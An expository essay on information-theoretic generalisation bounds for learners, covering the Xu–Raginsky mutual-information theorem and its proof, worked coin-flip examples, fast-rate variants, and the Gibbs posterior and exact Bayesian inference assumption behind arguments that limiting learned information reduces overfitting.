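# Why limiting the information a learner extracts from its training data should improve generalisation, and where the argument needs exact inference

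## Overfitting as information about the training set

Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that predictions on new examples suffer. This can be made exact in terms of information. A training procedure can overfit its examples only if it takes up a great deal of information about them, so limiting that information should improve predictions on new examples. A theorem supports this for every kind of training procedure. Applying it to neural networks, however, usually means calculating an amount of information inside a probabilistic model and treating it as the amount that a real training run extracts. The standard justification for doing so assumes exact Bayesian inference, which nobody can carry out on a network of any substantial size.

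### Training error, test error and random labels

In the usual setting of statistical learning theory, a training set S consists of n examples drawn independently from a source, which is a fixed but unknown probability distribution over examples. In image classification, an example is a picture together with its label. CIFAR-10, a dataset common in this literature, has 60,000 small pictures in ten classes (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on), of which 50,000 are normally used for training. Training chooses a network's weights W, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A loss function scores the weights on a single example. It may count mistakes, or it may be the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer.

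The training error is the average loss over S. The test error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the source, which people estimate with examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Because the test error is the sum of the training error and the gap, a good learner has to keep both small, as Xu and Raginsky (2017) stress in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. A small gap alone is easy to achieve. If one picture in ten is a cat, a program that calls every picture a cat is wrong about nine times in ten on both training pictures and new ones.

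Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) give the clearest demonstration of a large gap between training and test accuracy in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, and it got 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The network again got 100% on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gets 10%. The gap grew from about 14 points to about 90, although training took only a small constant factor longer. When they randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

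Both networks fitted perfectly and one of them was useful, so perfect fit is not the same thing as overfitting. The architecture, the number of weights and the optimiser were the same in both runs, so any account of the gap that depends only on those must give the same answer for both. Classical learning theory gives an account of this kind, bounding the gap through the richness of the set of functions that a learner can return. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that for modern networks this set is so large that the bounds become vacuous, meaning true but no stronger than what everyone already knew.

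The runs differed in how much information the weights had to hold. A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this figure as the baseline length for encoding the labels, and no code can shorten random labels on average. Weights that let the network reproduce all of them must therefore contain 166,000 bits about the labels. That is only a tenth of a bit per weight, so there is plenty of room. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-type language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found about 0.8 for a family of very small transformers. The weights need not hold this much information about true labels. A cat's label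 is largely predictable from the picture and from what other cats look like, so the weights need not store it as a separate item.

### The learner as a channel

To turn this into a definition, Xu and Raginsky treat a learner as a noisy communication channel. The training set goes in, the weights come out, and the conditional distribution P(W|S) completely describes what happens between. It is a distribution because most training is partly random, with random starting weights and a random order of examples. The learner doesn't have to use Bayes' rule or be a neural network. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, trace the idea back through several earlier papers and note its advantage, that the tools of communication theory apply immediately.

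Three of those tools are needed here. The entropy of a random quantity, H(A) = −E[log p(A)], measures how uncertain it is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another:

I(S;W) = H(S) − H(S|W).

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)], measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q, and is zero only when they are equal. It gives a second formula for the same mutual information:

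I(S;W) = E_S[ KL( P(W|S) ‖ P(W) ) ],

where P(W) is the distribution of the weights averaged over all the training sets that might have turned up. In words, it is how much the weights from one particular training set stand out from the weights one would get in general.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) describes two extreme learners. One returns constant weights, or pure noise, whatever the data. Then P(W|S) equals P(W) for every S, so each KL term is zero, and so is the mutual information. The other stores a copy of the data in its weights. If the data are n random ten-way labels, there are 10ⁿ equally likely copies. P(W|S) puts all its probability on one of them, while P(W) gives that copy probability 10⁻ⁿ. The KL divergence is therefore log 10ⁿ = n log 10, the entire entropy of the labels. The learner that ignores its data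 has no generalisation gap on average but predicts at chance, so the aim cannot be to drive the information to zero.

I(S;W) is a property of the learning procedure and the data source together, because both formulas average over all the training sets the source could have produced, not only the one used. It therefore cannot be computed from a single trained network, which makes it hard to measure.

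### The source and the accidents of the sample

Some of what a learner takes from S is worth having. The shape of a cat's ears is a fact about the source, and new pictures share it. That picture 31,407 has a scratch in one corner is an accident of the sample, and new pictures do not. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2022), in *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression*, call the corresponding quantities relevant and residual information. If the source is itself uncertain, and the data are the only route by which it influences the weights, the total splits exactly:

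I(S;W) = I(W; source) + I(S;W | source).

Suppose an observer knows the source completely but has not seen the training set. The last term can be read as how much this observer would learn about the training set by looking at the weights, an interpretation that comes from *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020).

A toy example illustrates the split numerically. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%. Somebody picks one at random and tosses it three times, and the task is to predict its next toss. The source is the choice of coin, and the three tosses are the training set.

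| Learner | I(S;W), bits | About the source | About the accidents | Error on the three tosses | Error on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts heads regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps only the majority result | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 9% | 12% |
| Keeps all three tosses, predicts the majority result | 2.27 | 0.86 | 1.41 | 9% | 12% |

Keeping one bit preserves nearly all the information the tosses contain about the coin. Keeping all three adds 0.04 bits about the coin and 1.23 bits about accidents of the sample. Yet the last two learners make identical predictions and have the same gap, about three points. A gap requires information about these accidents, but a learner can also keep such information without harm.

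The two parts grow differently with the amount of data. The tosses can give at most one bit about which coin it is, while each further toss adds almost half a bit of accidental information. Achille and Soatto make the same observation about networks: information about the source has a fixed ceiling, while a learner that memorises needs an amount of information that grows in proportion to n. They also show why ordinary training pushes towards memorising. On average over training sets, the log loss on S is the sum of three terms minus a fourth. The three are the error that would remain even if the source were known, the information about the source that the weights have missed, and a penalty for using the weights' information badly. The fourth is the information that the weights hold about the labels beyond what the source explains. Because this term is subtracted, each nat of memorised labels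 lowers the total training loss by one nat without improving predictions on new examples.

In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of information a network is using. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =", which may have stored the line or learned to multiply. They measured storage with random strings, which remove the ambiguity because they contain nothing general to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure the generalisable information. They compare the number of bits needed to encode the training labels one after another, using a model that improves as it goes, with the number needed at the final model's test loss. In their analysis random labels score close to zero, because a model that has fitted them has learned nothing that helps it predict new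 ones.

Mutual information counts both parts only when the source is uncertain, as with the coins. Xu and Raginsky's theorem holds the source fixed, which leaves nothing to learn about it, so all of I(S;W) concerns accidents. A Bayesian model spreads probability over many possible sources, so mutual information calculated inside it includes both parts. Neither part can be negative, so a limit on the total also limits the information about accidents, averaged over the sources the model allows. This limit may be wasteful, because it also restricts the information worth having.

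### Bayes' rule and what a learner returns

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(W), a distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing data, and a likelihood p(S|W), the probability of the data under given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the exact posterior:

p(W|S) = p(S|W) p(W) / p(S), where p(S) = ∫ p(S|W) p(W) dW.

Both p(S) and the exact posterior are easy to compute for the coins. Suppose the tosses give two heads and a tail. The heads-coin produces that sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the tails-coin with probability 0.009. Each coin has prior probability one half, so p(S) is 0.045, and the exact posterior gives the heads-coin 90%.

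The normalising constant p(S) is hard to compute for a network. It is a sum of two terms for the coins, but for a network it is an integral over every setting of the weights and has no closed form. Even if each weight in the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues could take only two values, the sum would have 2 to the power 1,649,402 terms, a number with almost half a million digits, and each term would need a pass through the training set.

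A learner that sets out from this model can end up returning any of three things.

- **A sample from the exact posterior.** After two heads and a tail, such a learner would return the heads-coin nine times in ten and the tails-coin otherwise. For networks this is an ideal that sampling methods approach. They run a random walk through the weights that needs only the product p(S|W)p(W), not the constant. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that a sampling run now costs about as much as the training run before it, where it used to cost 10 or 100 times more, and they list successes with up to 218 million sampled weights. They also say that the walk stays in a limited region of a very complicated posterior, so the samples remain approximate.
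- **A sample from a variational posterior.** Here one picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member q closest in KL divergence to the exact posterior. The usual family is the Gaussian mean-field one, in which every weight has its own mean and variance and is independent of all the others. The search avoids p(S) through an identity: E_q[log p(S|W)] − KL(q‖prior) equals log p(S) − KL(q‖exact posterior). Since log p(S) does not depend on q, making the left side large makes the divergence small. The divergence reaches zero only if the family contains the exact posterior, and for networks a mean-field family generally does not.
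- **A point estimate.** This is a single weight vector, such as the one with the highest posterior density, and it is what ordinary training produces. For the coins it would be the heads-coin every time, and the remaining 10% of doubt disappears.

All three are learners in the sense of P(W|S), so each has a mutual information with its training set, and the three amounts need not be equal. The exact posterior also depends on its model. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, point out that people often choose priors because they make computation easy. A model is well-specified if its assumptions include the process that produced the data, and exact inference in a misspecified model gives the posterior that follows from wrong assumptions.

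### The intuition and its links

Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information*, describe overfitting as "learning too much information about the training data". Intuitively, then, limiting the information a learner extracts should improve generalisation. They wanted to explain why mean-field inference, which people adopt for convenience, often reduces overfitting as well.

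Kunze and colleagues' argument has three steps, which rely on different assumptions. The first is Xu and Raginsky's theorem that the mutual information between real training sets and the weights a learner actually returns (the learner's information) bounds the learner's expected generalisation gap. This holds for any learner, Bayesian or not, under a mild condition on the loss. The second step is a calculation inside a probabilistic model, where noise on the weights sets an upper limit, the capacity, on the mutual information between data and weights (the model's information). The third step substitutes the model's information for the learner's information. This is the step that requires the learner to sample from the exact posterior of a well-specified model.

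They acknowledge that their own training does not meet the condition, because it returns a point estimate in the noisy model. They suggest either making inference more accurate, which would bring the learner closer to the model, or working out directly how much information the training dynamics pass from the data to the learner, so that the argument would no longer need the model.

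## How mutual information bounds the gap between training and test error

Kunze and colleagues' argument starts from a theorem that applies to any learner and that grew out of work on how researchers analyse data. Statistical theory assumes that researchers choose their hypotheses before they gather data. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out that researchers in practice share and reuse data and keep generating new hypotheses. Patterns found by searching a data set then tend to look stronger than they are. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the same group described two protections. An analyst can use differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that no single record changes the output much, or can restrict the output to something that a short string describes.

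Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replaced both protections with a single quantity. They imagine a data scientist, Alice, who has 1,000 people's weights at three dates and the activity of 2,000 genes in their blood. She decides in advance which weight change to study and reports the gene that correlates with it best. That correlation is probably partly due to luck, so it will tend to shrink in a new sample. Bob plots the same data, picks the more interesting pair of dates, drops the less active half of the genes, and reports the remaining gene with the best correlation. His result is probably biased too, but no standard correction fits what he did.

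In their model an analyst could report any of m estimates φ₁, …, φₘ, whose true values are μ₁, …, μₘ, and looks at the data before choosing number T. If the noise in each estimate has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √(2 I(T;φ)).

If an analyst chooses which estimate T to report before seeing the data, the mutual information I(T;φ) between that choice and the estimates φ is zero, and so is the bias. If the analyst instead reports the largest of m independent estimates that are pure noise, the information is ln m and the bias approaches σ√(2 ln m) as m grows, so the bound is nearly exact for large m. Only information about the noise in the estimates matters. For example, if the analyst reports the mean of the biomarker whose measurements vary most, the choice depends entirely on the data. But with normally distributed data, sample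 means are independent of sample variances, so I(T;φ) is zero and there is no bias.

A learner does the same thing as Alice and Bob. The candidate weights are the possible analyses, their training errors are the estimates, and their test errors are the true values. Russo and Zou's result covers a finite list of candidates. Xu and Raginsky extended it to continuous weights, and replaced information about the candidates' training errors with I(S;W), information about the whole training set. That amount is never smaller, so the bound is never tighter, but it is much easier to work with. Their theorem is

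|E[test error − training error]| ≤ √( 2σ² I(S;W) / n ),

where the expectation runs over training sets and over the randomness of training.

### The proof

The condition on the loss needs a definition. A random quantity U is σ-sub-Gaussian if

log E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every number λ.

The theorem requires that, for every setting of the weights, the loss on a random example is σ-sub-Gaussian. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if log E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality, so the condition rules out tails heavier than a normal distribution's. Any random variable confined to an interval [a, b] satisfies it with σ = (b − a)/2, so a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise satisfies it with σ = 1/2.

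Let L(w) be the test error of weights w, L_s(w) their average loss on a data set s, and D(s,w) = L(w) − L_s(w). If we train on S and get W, the average of D(S,W) is the expected generalisation gap. If we instead pair W with a fresh data set that had no part in its training, the average of D is zero, because a fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of test error. The whole gap therefore comes from the dependence between the weights and their training set. Let P be the joint distribution of the trained pair and Q the distribution of the fresh pair. The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is a third form of the mutual information I(S;W).

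The next step is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function F of the data set and the weights,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − log E_Q[exp(F)].

If a score F is high on average under P but rarely high under Q, the KL divergence of P from Q must be large, because KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − log E_Q[exp(F)]. To prove this inequality, we multiply Q by exp(F) and normalise to get a new probability distribution. The left side minus the right side equals the KL divergence of P from this new distribution, which cannot be negative.

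Now let F = λD. Under P its average is λ times the gap. Under Q, hold the weights fixed for a moment. Then D is an average of n independent terms, each σ-sub-Gaussian, and logarithms of this kind add up over independent terms, so the total is at most n × (λ/n)²σ²/2 = λ²σ²/2n. This holds for every setting of the weights, so it also holds when the weights are random. Together,

I(S;W) ≥ λ × gap − λ²σ²/2n for every λ.

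The right side is a quadratic in λ that peaks at λ = n × gap/σ². Substituting that value gives I(S;W) ≥ n × gap²/(2σ²), and solving for the gap gives the theorem. If the gap is negative, the best λ is also negative, so the bound holds for the absolute value.

Xu and Raginsky apply the inequality to the plain training loss, where the proof above uses D. Test error varies between weights, and that variation doesn't shrink as n grows, so strictly speaking their proof needs a stronger condition than the one they state. Subtracting the test error first, as Russo and Zou do with μ, fixes the proof and leaves the theorem unchanged.

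### The best of 1,000 coin-flip predictors

Suppose each example is a serial number paired with the result of a fair coin flip. Each of 1,000 predictors is a fixed table with a random guess for every possible serial number. The learner gets 1,000 examples and returns the predictor that guesses the most of them correctly. No predictor can beat 50% on new flips, so any training accuracy above 50% is overfitting.

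The weights W here are the index of the chosen predictor. A choice among k options has entropy of at most ln k, so the information is at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, or about ten bits. With σ = 1/2, the bound on the gap is √(6.9/2,000) = 0.059. Each predictor's training accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.0158, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the actual gap is about 0.051. The chosen predictor scores about 55.1% in training and 50% on new data.

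| How the learner chooses | Information, at most (nats) | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor, before seeing the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the best 100 of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| The best of 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| The best of 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The second row uses Russo and Zou's result on random selection. Choosing at random from the top m₀ of m candidates leaves ln m₀ nats of uncertainty about the choice even when the data are known, so the information falls to ln(m/m₀). This randomness nearly halves the gap.

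Information can also be far below ln k without any noise. If we add one predictor that is right 70% of the time, it will win on practically every training set. Knowing which predictor won then reveals almost nothing about the particular flips, so both the information and the gap are close to zero. A bound that used only the number of predictors would still give 0.059. Russo and Zou simulated a case like this with 1,000 noisy estimates, one of which had a true signal. As they made the signal stronger, the bias fell along with the entropy of the choice.

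The same arithmetic applies to the common practice of choosing a model by its test accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures. If a researcher trains 20 networks without those pictures and publishes the one that does best on them, the choice carries at most ln 20 = 3.0 nats of information about the test set, and the published accuracy overstates the network's true accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average. The researcher might instead design 100 networks in turn, each after seeing how the last one did. Xu and Raginsky show that the information from successive steps adds up, by the chain rule for mutual information. If the researcher sees only whether each network beat the previous best, the total is at most 100 ln 2 = 69 nats and the bound is 5.9 points. If the researcher sees each exact score, which has 10,001 possible values, the total can reach 921 nats and the bound is 21 points. *Information-Theoretic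 Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) covers training pipelines of this type, where people choose hyperparameters from earlier checkpoints, stop training according to observed performance, or select a final model after many uses of the same data.

### Where the bound becomes vacuous

For any loss between 0 and 1, the bound is √(I(S;W)/(2n)). Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give the form for a loss between a and b, (b − a)√(I(S;W)/(2n)). The gap between training and test error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if I(S;W) is below 2n nats, about 2.9 bits per training example.

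Networks can exceed this threshold. In the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the weights had to contain at least 166,000 bits about 50,000 labels, or 3.32 bits per example. The bound is then at least 107 points, while the actual gap was about 90. A useful guarantee requires much less information than the threshold allows, because the limit on information shrinks with the square of the gap. To guarantee an average gap of at most 10 points on 50,000 examples, the roughly 1.65 million weights in that experiment could together hold at most 1,000 nats (about 1,440 bits) about the training set.

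Russo and Zou also relate their information measure to an older measure of richness, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of two-way classifiers can label in every possible way. When the inputs are fixed and only the labels are random, a classifier's predictions carry at most about d ln(en/d) nats of information about the n training labels, where d is the VC dimension and e is 2.718. With d = 10 and 1,000 examples this is 56 nats, which gives a bound of 0.17 on the gap. The information also depends on the data and the training method and can be far smaller than this maximum, so the bound can still be useful when the VC dimension is very large.

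### What the proof uses

The argument uses independence between examples only once, when the logarithms add up to give the factor 1/n. Russo and Zou's inequality doesn't need independence. The bound σ√(2I) can still be used for time series or networks of related records, but σ must then describe how much the average over all the examples fluctuates, and it may not shrink as the data grow.

The condition on the tails is a real restriction for the log loss. A network that gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion has a loss of about 21, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) covers losses with somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma. The bound becomes √(2σ²I/n) + cI/n, where c measures how heavy the tail is. The extra term hardly matters when I is small compared with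 n.

The theorem bounds the average gap over training sets, and this is its weakest point in practice, where there is only one training set. Positive gaps on some training sets can also cancel negative gaps on others. Xu and Raginsky avoid this cancellation with a bound on the average absolute gap, √(2σ²(I + ln 2)/n), which is only slightly larger in the coin example, at 0.062 instead of 0.059. A high-confidence guarantee needs far more data. Suppose we want a predictor's training error to be within 5 percentage points of its test error with 95% probability. If the predictor were chosen independently of the data, 738 examples would be enough. With 6.9 nats of information, Xu and Raginsky's general result requires about 113,000.

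Much of that increase comes from using an average measure of information to bound the probability of a rare event. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) uses several stricter measures. One of them, maximal leakage, measures the most that seeing the weights could improve anyone's chances of guessing any feature of the data. With leakage ℒ, the probability of a gap larger than η is at most 2 exp(ℒ − nη²/2σ²). For a choice among 1,000 predictors, leakage is also at most ln 1,000, so the formula requires only about 2,100 examples.

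Their method compares the probability that the gap exceeds η when weights are paired with their own training set with the same probability when they are paired with a fresh one. Reducing each pairing to whether the gap exceeds η cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the original pairings limits how much the two probabilities can differ. This gives tighter inequalities than earlier work for several measures of divergence. For the KL divergence it only matches the best inequality known, and it recovers Xu and Raginsky's average bound up to a constant factor. The method therefore improves the confidence statements but not the average bound.

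The proof does not use a prior, a likelihood or Bayes' rule, so the learner can be gradient descent, a decision tree or a person's guess, provided that I(S;W) is the information that procedure actually extracts from the training data. The proof also does not need a correct model of the data. The labels can be pure noise, as in the coin example, because the sub-Gaussian condition applies to the loss under the true data distribution, whatever that is.

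Banerjee and Montúfar show how a prior can come in as a tool. For any distribution Q over weights that doesn't depend on the training set,

E_S[ KL( P(W|S) ‖ Q ) ] = I(S;W) + KL( P(W) ‖ Q ).

The average divergence from a prior is therefore never less than the mutual information, and equals it when the prior is P(W), the distribution of the learner's output averaged over training sets. Computing P(W) requires knowing the data source. The average divergence from a prior that can be written down is still an upper bound on the mutual information, even if the prior doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs.

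### The gap is not the test error

In the coin table, choosing at random from the best 100 predictors cut the gap from 0.051 to 0.028, but only by lowering the training score. Both learners are still right about half of new flips. Limiting information reduces test error only if the gap shrinks by more than the training error grows.

For a learner that simply returns the best-fitting candidate there is a convenient guarantee covering both. On average its training error is no higher than the test error of the best candidate, since that candidate was available and the learner preferred something that fitted at least as well. Xu and Raginsky conclude that its expected test error exceeds the best candidate's by no more than the bound on the gap. In the coin example with the added 70% predictor, the best test error is 30%, so the best-fitting predictor has an expected test error of at most about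 36%. (In fact it will be 30%.)

With a very large set of candidates this guarantee is useless, and limiting information can help. Xu and Raginsky analyse a learner that adds random noise to each candidate's training error before picking the lowest. The user ranks the candidates beforehand, from most to least promising, and adds more noise to those lower in the ranking. If the best candidate is number i in the ranking and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected test error exceeds the best candidate's by at most (i^1.1 + 3)/n^(1/3). For a million examples and a network with 1,649,402 two-valued weights, the guarantee for plain best fit is an excess of 76 percentage points. With noise it is 4 points if the best network is first in the ranking, and again useless if it is in the thousands. The noise therefore helps to the extent that the user ranked the best network near the top.

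Xu and Raginsky also consider a learner that minimises training error plus a penalty on I(S;W). Because I(S;W) depends on the unknown data distribution, they replace it with the divergence from a prior, and the solution is the Gibbs posterior. Simeone and Romano more loosely interpret gradient noise, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and data augmentation as ways to reduce the same information.

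### Slow rates, fast rates and the inequalities of 2026

If the information stays fixed as the data grow, the bound falls as 1/√n, known as the slow rate, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many examples. The information usually grows with n, though. Simeone and Romano cite results showing that for stochastic gradient descent with suitable step sizes it grows only like log n, so the bound still goes to zero. For a learner that memorises its training data, the information grows in proportion to n and the bound does not shrink.

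The true gap often falls much faster than Xu and Raginsky's bound. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a biased coin. The learner sees n flips that come up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and returns their average. Its loss is the squared difference between that average and each new flip. The exact gap is 2p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.00048 for p = 0.4 and 1,000 flips. The average contains about 4.2 nats of information about the flips, so Xu and Raginsky's bound is 0.046. That is nearly a hundred times too large, and the ratio grows with n.

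Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, trace this to the choice of σ. Even somebody who knew p exactly would pay a loss that jumps between 0.16 and 0.36 from flip to flip. All good predictors share this fluctuation, so it cannot favour one over another, but σ includes it. They subtract it by using the excess loss, which is a predictor's loss on an example minus the best predictor's loss on the same example. As the learner gets closer to the best predictor, its excess loss fluctuates less, and σ² itself shrinks like 1/n. In their version of the example the data are normally distributed with variance v. The true gap is 2v/n, the usual bound falls as 1/√n, and the bound with excess loss is at most 2.83v/(n − 1). (They measure information one example at a time, because the total is infinite there.)

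The fast rate holds under a general condition. Let r be the excess loss over the best predictor. Suppose there are constants η > 0 and 0 < c ≤ 1, not depending on n, such that log E[exp(−ηr)] ≤ −cη E[r], where the expectations are over weights and fresh examples drawn independently of them. Then, for a learner that minimises training loss, the gap is at most of order I(S;W)/n, without the square root. The condition fails when predictors that are worse than the best on average still beat it too often on individual examples. Losses within a fixed range meet the condition when the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant multiple of its mean. The log loss meets it when the model is well-specified, so a correct model can give a faster rate, although the original theorem does not require one.

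A learner that makes no mistakes on its training set gets the fast rate for a simpler reason, and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows why. Let F(s,w) be −n log(1 − L(w)) if weights w make no mistakes on s, and minus infinity if they make any. Weights with test error L(w) get through a fresh set of n examples without a mistake with probability (1 − L(w))ⁿ, so E_Q[exp(F)] is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The inequality reduces to I(S;W) ≥ E[−n log(1 − L(W))], and therefore

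expected test error ≤ 1 − exp(−I(S;W)/n).

The same bound follows from an inequality due to the statistician Tong Zhang, which Banerjee and Montúfar use as the basis of their account. When I/n is small, the bound is about I/n. For a network that stored 50,000 random ten-way labels and nothing else, I/n is ln 10 and the bound is exactly 90%, the error rate of guessing. The square-root bound gave 107 percentage points for the same network.

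The bound also gives a minimum for the mutual information when the gap is known. Zhang and colleagues' network, trained on true labels, fitted its training set perfectly and had a test error of 14.25%. If that is typical of training sets of this kind, its weights held at least 7,700 nats (about 11,000 bits) of information about the training set. The square-root bound implies a minimum of only about 2,000 nats.

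*A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) extends the result for perfect fit to meta-learning, where a system trains on many tasks in order to learn new ones quickly. When training error is zero, its bound is inversely proportional to the number of tasks times the number of examples per task. In general, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of that product.

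Lu and colleagues changed the information term instead. They mix the n training examples with m others from the same source and measure how much the weights reveal about which ones the learner used. In their biased-coin example with p = 0.4, the bound for m = 1 levels off at 0.58 as the number of flips grows. A larger m makes the bound much tighter, and as m goes to infinity it becomes Xu and Raginsky's bound. Splitting the data into blocks and measuring each block separately tightens it further, though in this example the block version still falls only as 1/√n.

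Dividing by n does not make the bound go to zero if the information grows as fast as n. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) gives a family of learning problems in which this happens for some data distribution, and the fast-rate bounds do not go to zero there either.

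## What exact Bayesian inference adds to the bound

Xu and Raginsky's theorem holds for any learner, but it gives only an upper bound, which can be far from tight. For a learner that samples exactly from a Gibbs posterior, an equality holds instead, whether or not the model is correct. If the model is also well-specified, the information that the data provide about the truth equals the total extra loss that a Bayesian predictor incurs because it doesn't know the truth from the start.

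### The Gibbs posterior as a penalised fit

Since the bound on the gap grows with I(S;W), it is natural to charge the learner for information. Xu and Raginsky start from the training loss plus I(S;W)/γ, where a small γ makes information expensive. Because the source is unknown, they replace I(S;W) with its upper bound, the average KL divergence from a fixed prior p(W). The learner then minimises

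E[L_S(W)] + (1/γ) E_S[ KL( P(W|S) ‖ p(W) ) ].

This breaks up into a separate problem for each training set s, and the unknown source drops out. To solve one of them, define the Gibbs posterior

G_s(w) = p(w) exp(−γ L_s(w)) / Z_s,

where Z_s is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over any distribution P on the weights gives

γ E_P[L_s(W)] + KL(P ‖ p) = KL(P ‖ G_s) − log Z_s.

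The left side is the objective times γ. On the right, only the divergence from G_s depends on P, and it is zero when P equals G_s. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the exact solution.

At γ = 0 the data have no influence and the learner draws from the prior. As γ grows, the learner approaches plain minimisation of the training loss. With log loss and γ = n, the factor exp(−n L_s(w)) is the likelihood of the whole training set, so G_s is the exact Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule therefore minimises the sum of the expected total training loss and the divergence from the prior, with both measured in nats and weighted equally. Simeone and Romano point out that the same objective is used to fine-tune language models on human feedback, with the pretrained model as the prior. The penalty keeps the tuned model from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

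The prior is where a user's knowledge comes in. For losses between 0 and 1 and a countable set of candidates, Xu and Raginsky show that the Gibbs learner's expected test error exceeds the best candidate's by at most

(1/γ) log(1/p(w*)) + γ/(2n),

where w* is the best candidate. Suppose the user ranks the candidates, gives number i a prior probability proportional to 1/i², and sets γ = √n. The excess is then at most (2 ln i + 1)/√n, where i is the rank of the best one. With a million examples this is 0.1 percentage points if the best candidate is ranked first and 1.9 points if it is ranked ten-thousandth. The learner that adds noise to training errors had a guarantee of 4 points in the first case and a useless one in the second. The ranking still has to carry real knowledge. With equal prior probability on all 2 to the power 1,649,402 networks with two-valued weights, even the best choice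 of γ gives a guarantee of 151 points.

The constant Z_s is as hard to compute as the normaliser in Bayes' rule, but the divergence from the prior doesn't require it. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) proves that

KL(G_s ‖ p) = ∫₀^γ [ ℓ(t) − ℓ(γ) ] dt,

where ℓ(t) is the mean training loss of samples from the Gibbs posterior with t in place of γ. Someone can run a sampler at a series of values of t, plot the mean training loss, and measure the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss drops as soon as t leaves zero, the area is small and the resulting guarantee on test error is good. If it drops only at large t, the learner had to move far from the prior to fit the data. The formula assumes exact samples at every t, so errors in the sampler carry over into the estimate.

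### An equality for the gap

Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Characterization of the Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that a learner sampling from the Gibbs posterior satisfies

gap = [ I(S;W) + L(S;W) ] / γ.

The new quantity L(S;W) is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is mutual information with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped. If P is the distribution of weights paired with their own training set and Q is the distribution of weights paired with a fresh one, as in the proof of the general theorem, then I(S;W) is KL(P‖Q) and L(S;W) is KL(Q‖P).

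Written out, I is the average of log P(W|S) − log P(W) under P, and L is the average of log P(W) − log P(W|S) under Q. The weights taken alone have the same distribution in both pairings, so the log P(W) terms cancel when the two are added:

I + L = E_P[ log P(W|S) ] − E_Q[ log P(W|S) ].

For the Gibbs posterior,

log P(W|S) = log p(W) − γ L_S(W) − log Z_S.

The prior term depends only on the weights, so it has the same average under P and Q and cancels. The normaliser depends only on the data set and cancels for the same reason. This leaves γ times the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on a fresh data set minus the average loss on the training set.

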